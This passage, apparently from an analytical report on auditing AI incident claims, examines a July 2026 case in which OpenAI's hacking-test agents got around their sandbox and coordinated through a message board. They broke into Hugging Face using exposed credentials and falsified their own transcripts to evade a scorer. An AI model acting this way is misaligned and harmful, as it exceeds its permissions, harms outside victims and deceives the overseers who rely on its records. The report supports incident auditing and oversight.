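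The auditor should then divide the incident count by the amount of work the agents did. If a developer runs three times as many agents, it will probably have about three times as many incidents even if each run is as safe as before. The total matters for estimating the harm, while the rate per run shows whether the agents are behaving worse.

Incidents with outside victims are a partial check, because their discovery depends less on how hard the developer searches. Several break-ins disclosed in 2026 are some evidence of a real increase, since agents had to be capable enough to carry them out. But victims don't always notice, and companies and journalists were looking much harder by August than in April, so the disclosures alone can't show how much of the increase was real.

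Falling counts are just as ambiguous. The number of workplace injuries that US employers reported fell fairly steadily from 1992 to 2007. Over that period manufacturing jobs also declined, the recording rules changed in 2002, and some researchers thought the employer survey was missing injuries. GAO found that officials nevertheless often cited the decline as proof that their safety programmes worked. Half of the health practitioners in GAO's own survey knew of worksites that rewarded staff for few recorded injuries, and more than three quarters believed that workers sometimes did not report injuries because of such rewards.

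Regulators could discourage AI developers from looking for incidents if they rank them by the number they report. A company that reports 40 incidents may have more dangerous agents than one that reports four, or it may have searched its transcripts more carefully. If the regulator punishes it for the higher number without finding out which is true, both companies will have a reason to search less.

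## Checking one incident report: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent is given software with a known flaw and has to break in using that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but the agents weren't supposed to be able to reach the internet or each other. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages on a server OpenAI used to distribute software, and they also reached the internet through it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI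 connected it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of its records. An auditor can therefore compare the accounts with each other and, in places, with the underlying records.

### The records behind each account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is short, but OpenAI had no part in writing it. Hugging Face reported that the attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and was still working out whether the attack had affected any customers' data.

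The timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27 is much more detailed but less independent. OpenAI contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026). As quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, which Hugging Face reconstructed at least partly from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). This was probably the sandbox that the agents took over from a customer of the cloud company Modal and used to launch much of the attack. If so, OpenAI didn't control those logs, but the agents could have altered them. Hugging Face's own server logs would be better evidence.

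OpenAI had the most records. Its technical report, published on August 26, draws on transcripts, system logs and files that the agents had stored outside the company. It lists events from April to July, most of them timed to the minute. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the third account the same day. They worked from transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them.

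The best evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack is a match between records the two companies had collected separately. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had saved in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI is the source for this exchange, but it had little to gain by inventing a link between its agents and a crime.

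### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The outside researchers' report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. In the version on METR's site, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so this was a single investigation rather than two organisations checking each other.

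The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, on July 30–31, August 5–6 and August 15–16, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They also had a copy of the main message board. It contained 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send. After putting the fragments together, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

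The three investigators couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages about it. They call these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect some errors remain.

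The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attacking agents had used, so the model was partly reviewing its own actions. The other attacking agents used an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine work, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. They never caught the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

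### How the investigators found that most of the transcripts were missing

At first, OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators saw. It first gave them about 80 and a partial copy of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

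On August 3, they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data that would let them check. They also offered to proceed with the data they had, provided they could describe its limits. OpenAI took the second option, saying it would need much more time to assemble the rest.

On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by tracing from source. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. A sample of 15 is too small for a precise figure (the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 48%), but OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced only a quarter of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack.

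OpenAI then collected a more complete set. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They ran their test again on the enlarged set:

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote it, but not the action | 6 |
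| Found no author | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The transcripts' share is lower because many of them had gaps or stopped early. With only 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the agents' share runs from just under 95% to nearly 100%, so "well over" is slightly too confident. The interval for the transcripts' share runs from about 86% to 97%.

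The complaint about missing data greatly affected the findings. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified transcripts until they received the larger set. If they had published after the second visit, readers would have had no reason to suspect that some of the evidence was false.

But the completeness test wouldn't reveal a missing transcript if the agent had attacked Hugging Face without using the message board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board, and the investigators tested the selection with messages from the same board. To look for agents that didn't use it, an auditor could pick actions at random from Hugging Face's server logs and try to find each one in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues don't describe a test of this kind. They did search the transcripts for other places where agents had communicated, and thought that these accounted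 for a small minority of the messages.

Other parts of the record were also missing or uncertain:

- **Earlier messages.** OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, which it says erased the messages agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.
- **Possible changes to the board.** OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system it ran on. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages without success, but they had no transcripts from July 19.
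- **Times.** The transcripts didn't record when each action took place. The investigators estimated this from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

### Transcripts that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created themselves. Agents had found a shortcut to the answers that was against the rules of the test. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using it, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some made a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read transcripts.

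This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a transcript as a source record. The system recorded the false entries at the time and attributed them to a particular agent, so they would pass several of the usual tests of a good record. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed them. A developer's incident report could match such a transcript and still be wrong about what the agent did.

The investigators could recognise the false entries for three main reasons. Some results were plainly wrong, such as a command that should have printed one word and printed another. The transcripts also included the agents' reasoning, in which they described the tests and got excited when the tests worked. Finally, agents announced their methods on the message board, which gave the investigators a second record to compare with the transcripts. The agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even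 though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too.

These clues work well for finding experiments that an agent didn't try to hide. Every false entry the investigators found was a small test of this kind. They argue that if agents had also carried out large, well-hidden falsifications, there would probably be some of intermediate size, and they found none. This is reasonable, but their search missed at least one falsified transcript that they knew about from other evidence, so the 7% is a minimum.

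OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitoring systems use. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. The monitors may use a different log, or OpenAI may have meant only that no agent managed to rewrite earlier entries, which is also what the investigators found. Neither report explains the discrepancy, so an auditor should ask OpenAI for both the transcripts and the monitoring logs for some of the 96 agents.

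### Was the investigation independent?

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Most were about which models took part, what the agents did, why they did it, and whether they worked together or tried to hide it. OpenAI asked the investigators to add a question about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13.

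The investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents did to security, how OpenAI investigated, or whether its planned fixes would help. They also didn't examine incidents from May, when agents had already begun leaving each other messages during training, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Their report appeared together with OpenAI's technical report but isn't an audit of it, because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

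A fair objection is that nobody can investigate a company independently on these terms. OpenAI supplied all the transcripts and messages, and about $400,000 worth of free access to the model that analysed them. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. METR has a further reason to be gentle because its access depends on good relations with AI companies.

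Wijk and colleagues accept part of this. They write that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions. They point out that OpenAI didn't pay them for the assessment and that its staff were forthcoming. They also state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

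The reply makes a fairly convincing case that the investigators wrote what they believed, since they published several findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the false entries and the poor coverage of the first transcripts. It is less convincing on whether they saw everything they needed, because OpenAI chose at first not to give them the larger set of transcripts. A regulator with the power to demand records wouldn't have had to rely on OpenAI changing its mind.

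### Where the three accounts agree

| Fact | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | Do they agree independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents were inside Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | About two and a half days, ending July 13 | July 11 to 13 | Largely |
| How many agents took part | No total | Counts actions, not agents | About 700 | No, there is only one source |
| What they reached | 41 servers, four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Relied on the two companies | Only in outline |

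The first leak from a Hugging Face server in OpenAI's records was at 04:38 UTC on July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 14:14 on July 13 as the time of the last action in Hugging Face's timeline. The two times are about 58 hours apart, which fits Hugging Face's own figure of roughly two and a half days. The transcripts also show agents discovering on July 13 that their stolen credentials no longer worked. This supports the end date well, because Hugging Face knew when it had cut off access and the agents separately recorded the result.

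Hugging Face's timeline begins on July 9, whereas OpenAI traces the relevant events to July 8, when its agents reached the internet. Both accounts include preparations for the attack, so they differ mainly in how far back they go.

A similar explanation fits the seven-hour difference between the two accounts of when the message board began. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while the METR and Redwood investigators say an agent set up the board at about 23:00. The investigators also say this agent had discovered how to create entries seven hours before it used one to send a message. OpenAI probably dated the board from the first test entry, and the investigators from the first message.

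The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The attack count depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts and on a broad definition of taking part, which included searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Presumably, fewer agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's list of the systems its agents reached is much longer than the one in Hugging Face's first disclosure, but Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it published that disclosure. METR and Redwood can't resolve the difference, because they took some of the technical details from the companies' timelines. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate how far its agents got, so its count of 41 servers is believable as a minimum. It could have missed others, and Hugging Face's server logs would be the best place to look for them.

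Some differences remain unexplained. OpenAI says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on July 10, but the investigators say an agent found two at about that time. The investigators may have counted only the first two that the agent reported. According to the investigators, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its 898 tasks are impossible, but there were only 198 tasks (22%) for which OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer. Either the creators' estimate is too high or the models got some of their correct answers by cheating.

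The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to analyze a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents evidently wanted both, and the investigators say it was often hard to tell the motives apart.

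### A verdict on each claim

By GAO's standard, many of these figures are reliable as minimums but not as totals:

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Sufficiently reliable | The two companies separately found the same credentials and outside account |
| They were inside from July 11 to 13 | Sufficiently reliable | Hugging Face's timeline fits OpenAI's, and the transcripts support the end date |
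| Hundreds of agents took part | Sufficiently reliable | Transcripts and messages both show this |
| The number was close to 700 | Undetermined | One AI analysis, with a broad definition |
| The agents ran code on at least 41 Hugging Face servers | Sufficiently reliable | OpenAI had no motive to overstate it |
| They reached nothing beyond what OpenAI lists | Undetermined | No outsider has published a check against Hugging Face's server logs |
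| At least 96 transcripts contained false entries | Sufficiently reliable | The agents' reasoning and messages support it |
| The other 93% were accurate | Not sufficiently reliable | The search missed a known case and could miss well-hidden ones |
| The agents rarely tried to deceive people | Undetermined | An earlier AI search for deception had missed the false entries |
| OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught the attack | Undetermined | Only OpenAI has assessed this |

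The claim about deceiving people is the easiest to overrate, because OpenAI and the investigators both make it. They based it on overlapping sets of transcripts, and AI models did much of the reading, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one conclusion alone. The investigators say their searches can't rule out clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

OpenAI says its new monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, since the agents discussed their plans openly. An outside auditor could test the claim by running the monitoring on the July transcripts, mixed with ordinary ones, and counting how many it flags in each group. The test should include the 96 transcripts with false entries, to see whether the monitoring detects that something is wrong with them.
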